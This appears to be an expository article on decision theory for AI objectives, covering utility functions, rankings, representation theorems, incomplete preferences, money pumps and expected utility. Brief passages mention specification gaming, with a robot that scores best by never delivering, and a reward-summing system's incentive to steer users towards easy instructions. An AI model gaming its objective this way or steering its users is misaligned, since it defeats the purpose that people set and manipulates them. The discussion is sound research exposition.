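# When a stated goal and the ranking it induces agree, and what follows when they do not

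## What are a stated goal, a utility function and an induced ranking?

People usually state a goal in words. A machine that pursues the goal needs something more exact, typically a formula that gives each possible outcome a number. The numbers rank the outcomes from best to worst, and the machine works towards the best one it can reach. Most of the vocabulary for these steps comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and values bear on its choices. Economists also use it to describe consumers and firms, and computer scientists use it to describe programs that learn by trial and error.

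A stated goal, a utility function and the ranking it induces are different things, though writers often use one name for all three. "The system's goal" may refer to the instruction a person gave, the function a programmer wrote, or the outcomes the system brings about. Using one name is harmless for many purposes, but it causes confusion when the function ranks outcomes in an order that the person who gave the instruction would reject. A system can then score well on the function and still defeat the purpose of the instruction, which researchers call specification gaming.

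### From a sentence to behaviour

A *stated goal* is what someone says they want, in words. An *objective function* is the formula that a process maximises or minimises in pursuit of that goal. It is a *utility function* if it gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The *induced ranking*, or preference ordering, is the order in which the function places the outcomes. A system's *behaviour* depends on this ranking, on which outcomes the system can reach, and on which ones it believes it can reach.

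Researchers at DeepMind have used a similar division into "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour", according to Analytics India Magazine. The ranking comes between the blueprint and the behaviour. It is a convenient place to look for a mismatch because anyone with the formula can work out the ranking before the system runs.

Suppose a firm tells a delivery robot to "deliver the parcel". There are four possible outcomes: the parcel arrives on time (after 2 hours) and intact, late (after 5 hours) and intact, on time but damaged, or not at all. One programmer scores the result 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if not. Another uses minus the delivery time, so faster deliveries score higher. A parcel that never arrives has no delivery time, so the second programmer has to choose a number for it, perhaps without noticing. The clock might stop at 24 hours, or the software might treat the missing entry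 as zero.

| End state | 1 if delivered | Minus delivery time, clock stops at 24 hours | Minus delivery time, missing entry read as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time and intact | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Late and intact | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| On time and damaged | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Undelivered | 0 | −24 | 0 |

With ">" for "ranks above" and "=" for a tie, the rankings are:

- **1 if delivered:** on time and intact = late and intact = on time and damaged > undelivered
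- **Minus delivery time, 24-hour clock:** on time and intact = on time and damaged > late and intact > undelivered
- **Minus delivery time, missing entry read as 0:** undelivered > on time and intact = on time and damaged > late and intact

A robot does best under the last of these by never delivering anything. That is an absurd reading of the instruction, but it differs from the sensible version only in how the software treats a blank field.

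The sentence "deliver the parcel" does not select any of the three. Someone sending a vase would rather have it arrive late than broken, while someone sending court papers on the day of a deadline would accept a crushed envelope if it arrived on time, and both would use the same words. Even if we take the sentence to mean that every delivered state ranks above the undelivered one, 13 rankings of the four states satisfy it. Six put the delivered states in a strict order, six contain one tie among them, and one ties all three. That reading may already assume too much, since the sender of the vase might prefer a failed delivery that leaves it safe at the depot to having it arrive broken.

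"Delivered" describes one state at a time, whereas a preference compares two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) makes this distinction and adds that even a comparative sentence can leave the comparison unclear. Someone who says they prefer having a dog to having a cat may mean that they would rather have only a dog than only a cat. If they already own a cat, they may mean that they would rather have both than only the cat. A utility function has to assign a number to each combination, so whoever writes it settles questions that the speaker never considered.

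The list of outcomes raises the same difficulty. The economics chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* follows the economist Kenneth Arrow in requiring that descriptions of ranked items include "everything that matters to the agent". In its example, a person has no fixed preference between coffee and beer, only a preference between them at breakfast or after mowing the lawn on a hot day. The four parcel states omit the price of the delivery, the noise and the state of the neighbour's fence, so no formula defined on those states can take account of them.

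### Which link determines which

A utility function completely determines a ranking of outcomes. If $u(x)$ is the number the function gives to outcome $x$, then $x$ ranks at least as high as $y$ exactly when $u(x) \geq u(y)$. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so the ranking compares every pair of outcomes. If $u(x) \geq u(y)$ and $u(y) \geq u(z)$, then $u(x) \geq u(z)$, so the ranking also has no cycles.

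In the other direction a ranking determines only a class of functions. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains this with a sheet of lined paper. Jill writes the alternatives on it, better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. She can then number the lines however she likes, provided that higher lines get higher numbers. If the sender of the vase ranks the four states as on time and intact, late and intact, undelivered, on time and damaged, then the scores 3, 2, 1, 0 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 99, 5, −40. Such functions are *ordinally equivalent*: they rank all outcomes identically, whatever their numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* puts the same point by calling an ordinal utility function unique only up to transformations that keep the order. (Whether a given ranking has any such function at all is a matter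 for representation theorems.)

A sentence determines neither a function nor a ranking, as the vase and the court papers show.

A utility function matches its induced ranking by definition, and this is true even of the version that ranks undelivered parcels highest. The useful question is whether the ranking matches what the speaker meant. A test confirming that the robot maximises its score gives no evidence about this, and changing the numbers doesn't help if the order stays the same. If a firm responds to complaints about broken vases by raising the score for delivery from 1 to 10, its function still ranks a broken vase equal to an intact one.

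### States, histories, lotteries and policies

End states are one kind of thing that a function can rank. Three others matter as well.

A *history*, or trajectory, is the whole course of events. Two robots may leave identical parcels on the same doorstep at noon, one after taking the road and the other after crossing a flower bed. A ranking of the four end states must give both runs the same rank, but a ranking of histories can place one above the other.

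A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 90% chance of "on time and intact" and a 10% chance of "undelivered". Someone may be sure how they order the four end states and still not know whether they prefer this lottery to a guaranteed late delivery.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action, or mix of actions, to take in each state. Because traffic and weather are uncertain, a policy normally leads to a lottery over histories.

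Policies are the main concern of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard terms. A *state* is here the situation at one moment, for instance where the robot is and whether the parcel is on board. An *action* is what the robot does next. A *reward* is a number attached to each step, which a function chosen by the user computes from the state and the action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards *discounted*: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In symbols,

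$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end and the rewards are bounded, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. The average return of a policy, weighted by the probability of each history, is its expected return, and ranking policies by expected return gives the *policy ordering*.

Discounting can change a ranking even when the reward stays the same. In Murphy's example, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the only reward is a 1 at the goal. An agent that arrives after 15 steps gets $0.99^{15} = 0.86$, and one that arrives after 17 steps gets 0.84. If the reward is instead "1 if delivered", given at the moment of delivery, the undiscounted score ties early and late arrivals, but the discounted return ranks the early one higher. If the sender did not care about speed, the mismatch comes from $\gamma$, which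 a programmer may have chosen only to make the sums converge.

The delivery-time score behaves just as unexpectedly. Its natural form as a reward is −1 at every step until the parcel arrives. For a delivery after $T$ steps the discounted return is

$$-(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = \frac{\gamma^T - 1}{1 - \gamma}.$$

The term $\gamma^T$ is the return that "1 if delivered" gives the same delivery. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the delivery-time return is 100 times the "1 if delivered" return, minus 100. The delivery-time return is about −14.0 for arrival after 15 steps, about −15.7 for arrival after 17 steps, and −100 if the parcel never arrives. The two formulas disagreed about lateness as scores for end states, but they put every history in the same order as discounted rewards. Neither formula accounts for damage.

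When outcomes are uncertain, policies are ranked by expected return. Suppose a motorway policy delivers after 15 steps 90% of the time and otherwise never delivers, while a back-road policy always delivers after 17 steps. With the discounted "1 if delivered" reward, the motorway policy has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.77, against 0.84 for the back-road policy. The back-road policy therefore ranks higher, even though the motorway policy can produce the history with the highest return.

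*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines an objective specification as anything that ranks all the available policies in a given environment without gaps or cycles. A reward function together with a discount factor is one way to provide such a ranking. The paper compares whole rankings, not just the top policy, because training often fails to find the best policy, and an objective then gives a more useful signal if it also ranks the imperfect policies correctly.

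### Utility as a target and utility as a summary

Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, traces the word "utility" from usefulness to Jeremy Bentham's narrower sense, an object's tendency to produce benefit or happiness, and then to economists' use of it for a person's own good. Economists later gave it another meaning as well. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warn that people still confuse utility as welfare, which the parcel formulas do not measure, with utility as whatever motivates an agent. A soldier who chooses a painful death to save comrades gives that outcome a high utility only in the motivational sense.

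Besides welfare, utility can be a *target* or a *summary*. As a target, the function comes first, and some process searches for outcomes with high values. The delivery robot works this way if its software computes scores and picks the action with the best one. Utility is a summary when the choices come first and an observer looks for numbers that fit them. In this sense, utility "is not something people seek or accumulate", according to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Jill takes the banana because she prefers it to the apple, and the larger number next to "banana" only records her preference.

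Scholars disagree about what the summary describes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many economists treat preferences as only patterns in choice, while others take them to be states of mind that help cause choices. Choices also depend on beliefs, which is a difficulty for the pattern view. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison beside Juliet because he believes she is dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, so a ranking taken directly from his choice would place death above eloping. Similarly, a robot with an out-of-date map may take the slow road every day even though its objective function ranks early delivery above late.

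In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a written list of 500, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The larger models were more consistent. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chose A over B, B over C and C over A. The fitted function only summarizes a model's answers, but Mazeika and colleagues take the coherence of those answers as evidence that the models have values in a meaningful sense. They caution against confusing these values with a reward model, the separate scoring function that developers use as a target in training.

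Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such a summary also works as a target. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In each of 8,400 matched pairs, one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Judges who did not see the offers preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

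The models could do better work on these tasks. When the prompt simply urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The sponsor also had some effect, since entries written to win funding for a harmful cause beat entries with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. So a utility function can predict a system's choices very well even if the system doesn't work to increase it. But the experiment measured only writing quality, and the prizes existed only in a prompt, so the same rankings might still steer a model when its decisions have real effects.

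## When does a utility function represent a ranking exactly?

Every utility function induces a ranking, but some rankings can't be represented by any utility function. If a person's goals rank outcomes in such a way, any formula a programmer writes for those goals will get at least one comparison wrong. According to *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025), the central problem of mathematical decision theory is to find the conditions under which a ranking has a utility function. These conditions are simplest when every choice leads to a known outcome.

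### Complete and transitive rankings

The notation $x \succeq y$ means that outcome $x$ ranks at least as high as outcome $y$. If $x \succeq y$ holds and $y \succeq x$ does not, then $x$ ranks strictly higher, written $x \succ y$. If both hold, the outcomes tie, written $x \sim y$. A function $u$ *represents* the ranking if, for every pair of outcomes, $x \succeq y$ exactly when $u(x) \geq u(y)$.

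Any ranking induced by a utility function meets two conditions, which have standard names:

- **Completeness:** for every $x$ and $y$, either $x \succeq y$ or $y \succeq x$, or both.
- **Transitivity:** if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$, then $x \succeq z$.

People's answers often violate transitivity. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a questionnaire that asks for 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. Of about 1,300 people who had answered by April 2018, only 15% were fully consistent, and the median respondent gave inconsistent answers about 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with the details listed in a different order. Almost everyone called these two equal, yet a quarter of respondents were inconsistent when comparing them with a third package. Much of this inconsistency may be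 noise from a long questionnaire, since people tend to revise such answers when someone points it out.

Other violations are systematic. Suppose a firm compares three delivery routes in pairs by speed, cost and care, and prefers the route in each pair that is better on at least two criteria. From best to worst, the routes rank a, b, c on speed; b, c, a on cost; and c, a, b on care. The firm then prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. A utility function would need $u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a)$, which is impossible.

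With finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity are also sufficient. A utility function that represents the ranking can assign 1 to the worst outcomes, 2 to the worst of the rest, and so on until every outcome has a number.

This method can fail on an infinite list, which may have no worst outcome. A different construction works for any *countable* set, meaning one whose members can be listed as $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ in some order. The outcome $x_1$ gets the number 0, and the others get their numbers one at a time. If $x_n$ ties with an earlier outcome, it gets the same number. Otherwise, transitivity ensures that every earlier outcome ranked below $x_n$ has a smaller number than every earlier outcome ranked above it. So $x_n$ can get the number halfway between the largest number below it and the smallest number above it, using −1 if no earlier outcome ranks below it and 1 if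 none ranks above it. Each pair of outcomes has its numbers after finitely many steps, and later steps don't change them.

A utility function may need values that are not whole numbers. Suppose someone ranks every even positive whole number above every odd one, and prefers larger numbers within each group. Infinitely many odd numbers then rank above 1 and below 2, but only finitely many whole numbers lie between any two scores, so whole-number scores cannot represent this ranking. The scores $-1/n$ for odd $n$ and $1 - 1/n$ for even $n$ do represent it.

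### Continuous outcomes and the lexicographic exception

Delivery times and sums of money can vary continuously, so their possible values cannot all be listed. In many such cases, a utility function can still represent the ranking exactly if the ranking is also *continuous*, meaning that whenever $x \succ y$, all outcomes close enough to $x$ rank above all outcomes close enough to $y$.

The economist Gerard Debreu proved the main result in the 1950s. Suppose each outcome is a list of $n$ real numbers, and the set of outcomes is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two members. Then every complete, transitive and continuous ranking of the set has a continuous utility function.

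The proof starts from a countable set of outcomes that comes arbitrarily close to every other outcome. The construction for countable sets gives these their numbers. Continuity ensures that whenever $x \succ y$, some of the numbered outcomes rank strictly between them, because the ranking cannot jump as one moves along the line from $x$ to $y$. Every remaining outcome then takes the smallest number that is at least as large as the numbers of all the listed outcomes below it. The listed outcomes between $x$ and $y$ keep their two numbers apart. (Making the function continuous takes extra care in handing out the first numbers, so that they leave no gaps.)

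*The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) cites the general result that a ranking has a utility function if and only if it has a countable *order-dense* subset. A set of outcomes is order-dense if, whenever $x \succ y$, some member $z$ of the set satisfies $x \succeq z \succeq y$.

One natural goal fails this test. Suppose a sender wants the parcel in the best possible condition and cares about speed only to break ties. Let $a$ measure condition and $b$ measure speed, each on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. Then $(a, b) \succ (a', b')$ if $a > a'$, or if $a = a'$ and $b > b'$. This ranking is called *lexicographic* because it works like alphabetical order. It is complete and transitive but not continuous. The delivery (0.5, 1) ranks above (0.5, 0), but even the slightest extra damage to the faster parcel would put it below the slower one.

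No utility function represents this ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein give a proof by contradiction and credit the result to Debreu:

1. Suppose that $u$ represents the ranking. For each condition $a$, the fastest delivery beats the slowest, so $u(a, 0) < u(a, 1)$. These two numbers are the ends of an interval $I_a$.
2. If $a > a'$, then even the slowest delivery in condition $a$ beats the fastest in condition $a'$, so $u(a, 0) > u(a', 1)$. All of $I_a$ therefore lies above all of $I_{a'}$, and the intervals never overlap.
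3. Every interval contains a fraction, and intervals that do not overlap contain different fractions. Each real number $a$ between 0 and 1 would then have a fraction of its own.
4. The fractions are countable and the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not, so this is impossible.

The same is true of the whole plane, since a function for the plane would also work on the square.

A programmer might try a large weight instead, such as $1000a + b$. This gives 500.1 to a slow parcel in condition 0.5001 and 501 to a fast one in condition 0.5, so the fast parcel ranks higher when the slow one should. A larger weight makes these errors rarer but never removes them.

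The difficulty disappears on a finite grid. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example, a customer at a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. If rows are numbered from the screen and columns from the left, the function $50 \times \text{row} - \text{column} + 1$ numbers the seats from 1 for the worst to 2,000 for the best. Similarly, if the robot records condition and speed in hundredths, $101a + b$ works, since one step in condition adds 1.01 and speed can add at most 1. If the firm later installs sensors that record thousandths, higher speed can outweigh better condition under the same formula. Another solution is to use values outside the real numbers, as Rizza does to construct utility functions for the lexicographic plane.

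### Which changes to a function keep the ranking?

Suppose $u$ represents a ranking. Then $v$ represents the same ranking if and only if $v(x) = f(u(x))$ for some strictly increasing function $f$ on the values that $u$ takes. In that case, $u$ and $v$ are ordinally equivalent.

If $v(x) = f(u(x))$ for a strictly increasing $f$, then $u$ and $v$ represent the same ranking, because $f$ keeps larger numbers larger and equal numbers equal. Conversely, suppose that $u$ and $v$ represent the same ranking, and define $f$ by $f(u(x)) = v(x)$. Then $f$ is well defined, because if $u(x) = u(y)$, then $x \sim y$, so $v(x) = v(y)$. It is also strictly increasing, because if $u(x) > u(y)$, then $x \succ y$, so $v(x) > v(y)$.

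A programmer can double every score or add 100 to each without changing the ranking, but squaring the scores can change it. Deliveries that take 2, 5 and 24 hours have scores of −2, −5 and −24. Squaring turns these into 4, 25 and 576, which puts the slowest delivery first. Rounding the times down to whole days keeps the slowest delivery last but ties the other two.

An optimiser normally chooses from only some of the outcomes, its *feasible set*. Two functions $u$ and $v$ pick the same best options from every feasible set exactly when they rank all pairs alike. If they rank all pairs alike, an option that scores at least as high as everything else in the set under $u$ also does so under $v$. Conversely, if they pick the same best options from every two-member set $\{x, y\}$, they rank every pair alike, because $x$ is among the best options under $u$ exactly when $u(x) \geq u(y)$, and likewise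 for $v$. Dean uses the same idea in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* to recover a ranking from choices, by asking whether someone would choose $x$ when the only alternative is $y$.

Picking the same outcomes from one feasible set is only weak evidence that two scores represent the same ranking. One version of the delivery-time score stops the clock at 24 hours, and the other reads a blank delivery time as zero. Both pick the same outcomes whenever the robot has to deliver, so a test that always ends in a delivery would not distinguish them. If the robot can also leave the parcel at the depot, the version that reads a blank as zero picks that option.

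Removing options can also reveal that two rankings differ. The senders of the vase and the court papers both rank "on time and intact" first, so they agree on the best outcome when all four are feasible. If an accident closes the only smooth road and rules that outcome out, the vase's sender would prefer it late and intact, while the court papers' sender would want them on time even if damaged.

### Goals stated as targets

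Many goals describe a target, such as delivering the parcel, keeping the temperature below 25 degrees, or winning the game. Read literally, such a goal ranks outcomes in two tiers, with the set $G$ of outcomes that meet the target above all the others. Any function that has one value on $G$ and a single lower value elsewhere represents this ranking.

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, examined this reading because the planning programs of the time used it. They objected that it gives no basis for choosing among plans that all reach the target, and no guidance when no plan can reach it. A person usually wants a finer ranking that breaks some of the ties. If every outcome in $G$ must stay above every outcome outside it, the four parcel outcomes allow 13 such rankings. Five outcomes can be ranked in 541 ways, counting ties, so ten outcomes split evenly by a target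 allow 541 × 541 = 292,681 rankings. All of these put the target first, so it is impossible to tell which one a system followed from a record of whether it met its target.

Even that requirement is often too strong. Wellman and Doyle give the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get them only after a very long time, or slip on a peel along the way, so many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without. They therefore defined a goal as a condition that makes an outcome at least as good when everything else stays the same. If a sender has the two goals "on time" and "intact", an on-time, intact parcel ranks highest and a late, damaged one ranks lowest. The goals don't determine whether late and intact is better than on time and damaged. If meeting a goal always makes an outcome strictly better when everything else stays the same, three complete rankings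 fit the goals, because either of these two outcomes may be better or they may tie.

Whether something counts as a goal also depends on how someone divides outcomes into features. A person likes wearing a raincoat in the rain and dislikes it in dry weather, so wearing one is not a goal when weather and clothing are separate features. Wellman and Doyle show that it becomes a goal if the features are chosen to allow comparisons only between outcomes in which it is raining. A list of goals is therefore hard to interpret without the accompanying description of outcomes.

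### Do people's goals form a complete ranking?

With the two parcel goals, the sender may have a complete ranking but not have mentioned it. The problem is harder if no complete ranking exists.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person may prefer neither to the other. If the two were exactly tied, adding a dollar to the egg would make the person prefer it, but for many people it would not. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*: neither option ranks at least as high as the other. The person can still pick one if they have to, so always choosing something does not show that a person's preferences are complete.

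A ranking can have gaps when it combines several considerations, even if each consideration gives a complete ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein mention a parent who ranks one option at least as high as another only if all the children do. If the children disagree about two options, the parent has no ranking between them. Weightier cases arise in politics and ethics, such as a choice between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life without political freedom.

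Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* draws on population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes and levels of happiness. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that certain sets of appealing principles cannot all hold in a complete ranking, because together they rank populations in a cycle. Eckersley responds by leaving some of the comparisons open. At least two comparisons in the cycle must be open, because if only one were, transitivity would settle it from the others.

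No single utility function can represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. A set $U$ of functions can:

$$x \succeq y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u(x) \geq u(y) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

Suppose one function measures market value and another measures sentimental value, and together they score the egg (9, 1), the egg with a dollar (9.1, 1) and the album (0, 8). Adding the dollar improves the egg, but the two functions rank the egg and the album in opposite orders with or without the dollar.

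A set of utility functions represents a ranking exactly if $x \succeq y$ holds when, and only when, every function in the set gives $x$ at least as high a value as $y$. Every transitive ranking in which each outcome ranks at least as high as itself has such a set, even if the ranking is incomplete. For each outcome $z$, let $u_z(x)$ be 1 if $x \succeq z$ and 0 otherwise. If $x \succeq y$, transitivity gives $u_z(x) \geq u_z(y)$ for every $z$. If $x \succeq y$ fails, then $u_y(y) = 1$ and $u_y(x) = 0$, so $u_y$ gives $x$ a lower value than $y$.

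Software that needs one number could add the two values, giving 10, 10.1 and 8. The total preserves the preference for the extra dollar, but it also ranks the egg above the album, which the person does not. A system maximising the total would always choose the egg over the album.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues make this point in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) as part of a broader critique of the *preferentist* approach. That approach holds that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the utilities of possible outcomes), and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the people it serves, combined in some way if there are several people. They argue that utility functions can only approximate human preferences, and they cite experiments that found incomplete preferences.

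Their other main objection would apply even to a complete ranking. People construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or health, but a ranking records only the resulting preferences. If we know only that someone ranked one essay above another, we can't tell whether they valued its accuracy or its wit, so we can't predict well how they would rank a new pair. This objection seems right, but it concerns what a ranking explains. Incompleteness is a more basic problem for a utility function because it makes exact representation impossible.

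Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are often willing to trade their values off within a narrow task, where a utility function can work well. They suggest building this restriction to narrow tasks into AI systems. A system that adds up rewards across all the instructions it receives has an incentive to steer its user towards instructions that are easy to satisfy. They propose that a system should instead have a complete ranking of histories that contain the same instructions at the same times, and preferential gaps between histories whose instructions or timing differ. It would then work hard on each task without reliably favouring one task over another. They say it remains unclear how to engineer this at scale.

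Eckersley lists options for a system that reaches a gap, such as doing nothing, choosing at random, asking a person and searching for a clearly better action, but considers none of them ideal.

### Money pumps and the case for completeness

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a capable agent would not keep gaps in its preferences for long, because others could exploit them. The argument is easiest to follow for cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a dean who has three job contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at \$5,000 (A), an associate professorship at \$5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at \$6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A for the much higher pay. Starting with A, the candidate pays \$20 to switch to C, \$20 to switch to B and \$20 to return to A, and so ends up with the original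 contract and \$60 less.

A candidate who foresaw this could stop at C, so Gustafsson gives a version that works against someone with foresight. Let A− be contract A minus a payment small enough that the candidate still prefers A− to B. The candidate holds A and knows that the dean will offer A−, then B, then C, stopping as soon as the candidate accepts one. At the last offer, the candidate would swap A for C. Refusing B therefore means ending up with C, so the candidate would accept B. Refusing A− therefore means ending up with B, so the candidate accepts A− at the start, even though refusing all three offers would have left them with A and no payment to make.

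Thornley attributes the money pump for completeness to the philosopher Ruth Chang. In it, an agent strictly prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. The agent may swap A for B, since it does not prefer A to B, and then swap B for A−, since it does not prefer B to A−. It has then made a *dominated* choice, because it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

Thornley replies that the agent's preferences don't require it to make both swaps. The agent can refuse any option it ranks below something it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it would keep B when offered A−.

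An agent that follows this policy never has to act against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it can take A now or choose between B and C later. It would wait only if at least one of B and C is not worse than A. The policy could make it act against a strict preference only if B were ruled out for being worse than A, and C, the remaining option, were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so the agent would not have waited.

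The policy considers only past choices, but some money pumps depend on future options. Suppose that giving up A for B would later allow the agent to swap B for A+, a slightly better version of A, and that the agent has preference gaps between B and both versions. If it keeps A, it ends up with less than it could have had. The policy allows this because the agent had not yet turned anything down. To avoid this outcome, the agent must compare whole plans at the start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Petersen has since developed a rule for choices over time that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

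A critic commenting on Thornley's essay proved that if an agent attaches a price to every switch between two outcomes, and no cycle of switches can extract money from it, then its strict preferences contain no three-step cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles is much weaker than showing that the agent has a utility function. The theorem also assumes a price for every switch, so it doesn't allow for gaps in the agent's preferences.

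Gustafsson would reject Thornley's policy for a different reason. His arguments assume that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available, but the policy makes the agent's choices depend on options that are no longer available. His assumption is plausible as a standard of rationality, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think Thornley's example counts against it. Thornley, however, is asking what advanced AI systems will do, and a system that can remember which options it declined could follow the policy whether or not doing so counts as rational.

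The requirement that strict preferences be transitive is more vulnerable. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that agents with incomplete preferences must either sometimes disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative or, on any plausible theory of how they should decide, violate transitivity. Doody also holds that incomplete preferences already expose an agent to money pumps, which Thornley denies.

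If Thornley is right, an agent can avoid dominated choices without having a utility function, but an observer cannot predict its choices without knowing which options it has already turned down. An agent that starts with B may accept A−, while one that gave up A to get B will refuse A−, even though both have the same preferences and the same two options.

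## What does a ranking of states leave out?

A complete ranking of end states is enough to pick the best action when every action has a known result, but few real actions do. A road may turn out to be closed, and a plan may pass through good and bad states before it reaches its end state. Two functions that rank every state identically can then favour different actions, because the sizes of the numbers they assign also matter.

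### The same ranking, opposite choices

Suppose a sender would most like a parcel to arrive on time, would accept it late, and would least like it to go undelivered. One programmer scores undelivered, late and on time as (0, 3, 4), and another scores them as (0, 1, 4). The two scoring functions are ordinally equivalent, meaning they rank the outcomes in the same order.

One morning a parcel can go by either of two roads. On the back road it will certainly arrive late. On the motorway it has a 50% chance of arriving on time and a 50% chance of never arriving.

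| Scores | Expected utility, back road | Expected utility, motorway |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 4) | 3 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 |
| (0, 1, 4) | 1 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 |

The robot with the scores (0, 3, 4) takes the back road, and the other takes the motorway. The ranking requires only that the score for "late" lie between 0 and 4, but the choice changes when that score passes 2. Different odds only move this threshold. If the motorway delivers on time with probability $p$, a robot takes the back road when "late" scores more than $4p$, and for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 the ranking allows scores both above and below $4p$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it makes no sense to compare the expected values of merely ordinal utilities.

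Programmers meet the same problem when they choose an error measure. Suppose a program has to predict how long a delivery will take, and past deliveries on the route took 1, 2 and 9 hours. For any single delivery, the absolute error and the squared error rank predictions identically, since closer is better under both. But across all three deliveries, a prediction of 2 hours gives the lowest average absolute error, while a prediction of 4 hours gives the lowest average squared error.

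### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get meaningful numbers, by starting from a ranking of lotteries instead of a ranking of outcomes. Write $pL + (1-p)M$ for the lottery that leads to $L$ with probability $p$ and to $M$ otherwise, and count a certain outcome as a lottery too. Besides being complete and transitive, the ranking has to meet two conditions:

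- **Continuity:** if $L \succeq M \succeq N$, then for some probability $p$ the lottery $pL + (1-p)N$ ties with $M$.
- **Independence:** for any $N$ and any $p$ above 0, $L \succeq M$ exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succeq pM + (1-p)N$. A part that two lotteries share makes no difference to how they compare.

The theorem concerns all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. A ranking of them meets the four conditions if and only if some function $u$ on the outcomes satisfies

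$$L \succeq M \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \geq \sum_x M(x)\,u(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under $L$. Another function $v$ represents the same ranking of lotteries in this way if and only if $v = \alpha u + \beta$ with $\alpha > 0$. Such a change is a *positive affine transformation*.

It is easy to check that a ranking by expected utility meets the conditions. For the other direction, let $t$ be the best outcome and $w$ the worst. If they tie, a constant function works. Otherwise:

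1. By continuity, each outcome $x$ ties with a gamble that gives $t$ with some probability and $w$ otherwise. Let $u(x)$ be that probability.
2. By independence, one can replace each outcome in a lottery $L$ with its equally good gamble. This turns $L$ into a single gamble that gives $t$ with probability $\sum_x L(x)\,u(x)$.
3. Independence also implies that a higher chance of $t$ is better, so lotteries rank by that sum.

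If $v$ also represents the ranking, it must assign $x$ and its gamble the same value. So $v(x) = u(x)v(t) + (1-u(x))v(w) = [v(t)-v(w)]\,u(x) + v(w)$, which is a positive affine transformation of $u$. Conversely, any such transformation changes every expected value in the same way, so it keeps their order.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they rate Bangkok equal to a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have the utilities 0, 3/4 and 1, or 1, 4 and 5. The gaps between the parcel scores (0, 3, 4) are in the same proportion. A sender with those utilities would choose the motorway only if its chance of an on-time delivery exceeded 75%, or 25% if the utilities were (0, 1, 4).

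A ranking of states omits this threshold, as does a report of only which of two results someone prefers. Each outcome between the best and the worst has its own threshold, so a strict ranking of $n$ outcomes leaves $n - 2$ numbers undetermined. A goal that sorts outcomes into just two tiers, such as "deliver the parcel" read literally, leaves none undetermined. All functions that represent it are positive affine transformations of one another, and they all rank the plan with the highest chance of delivery first.

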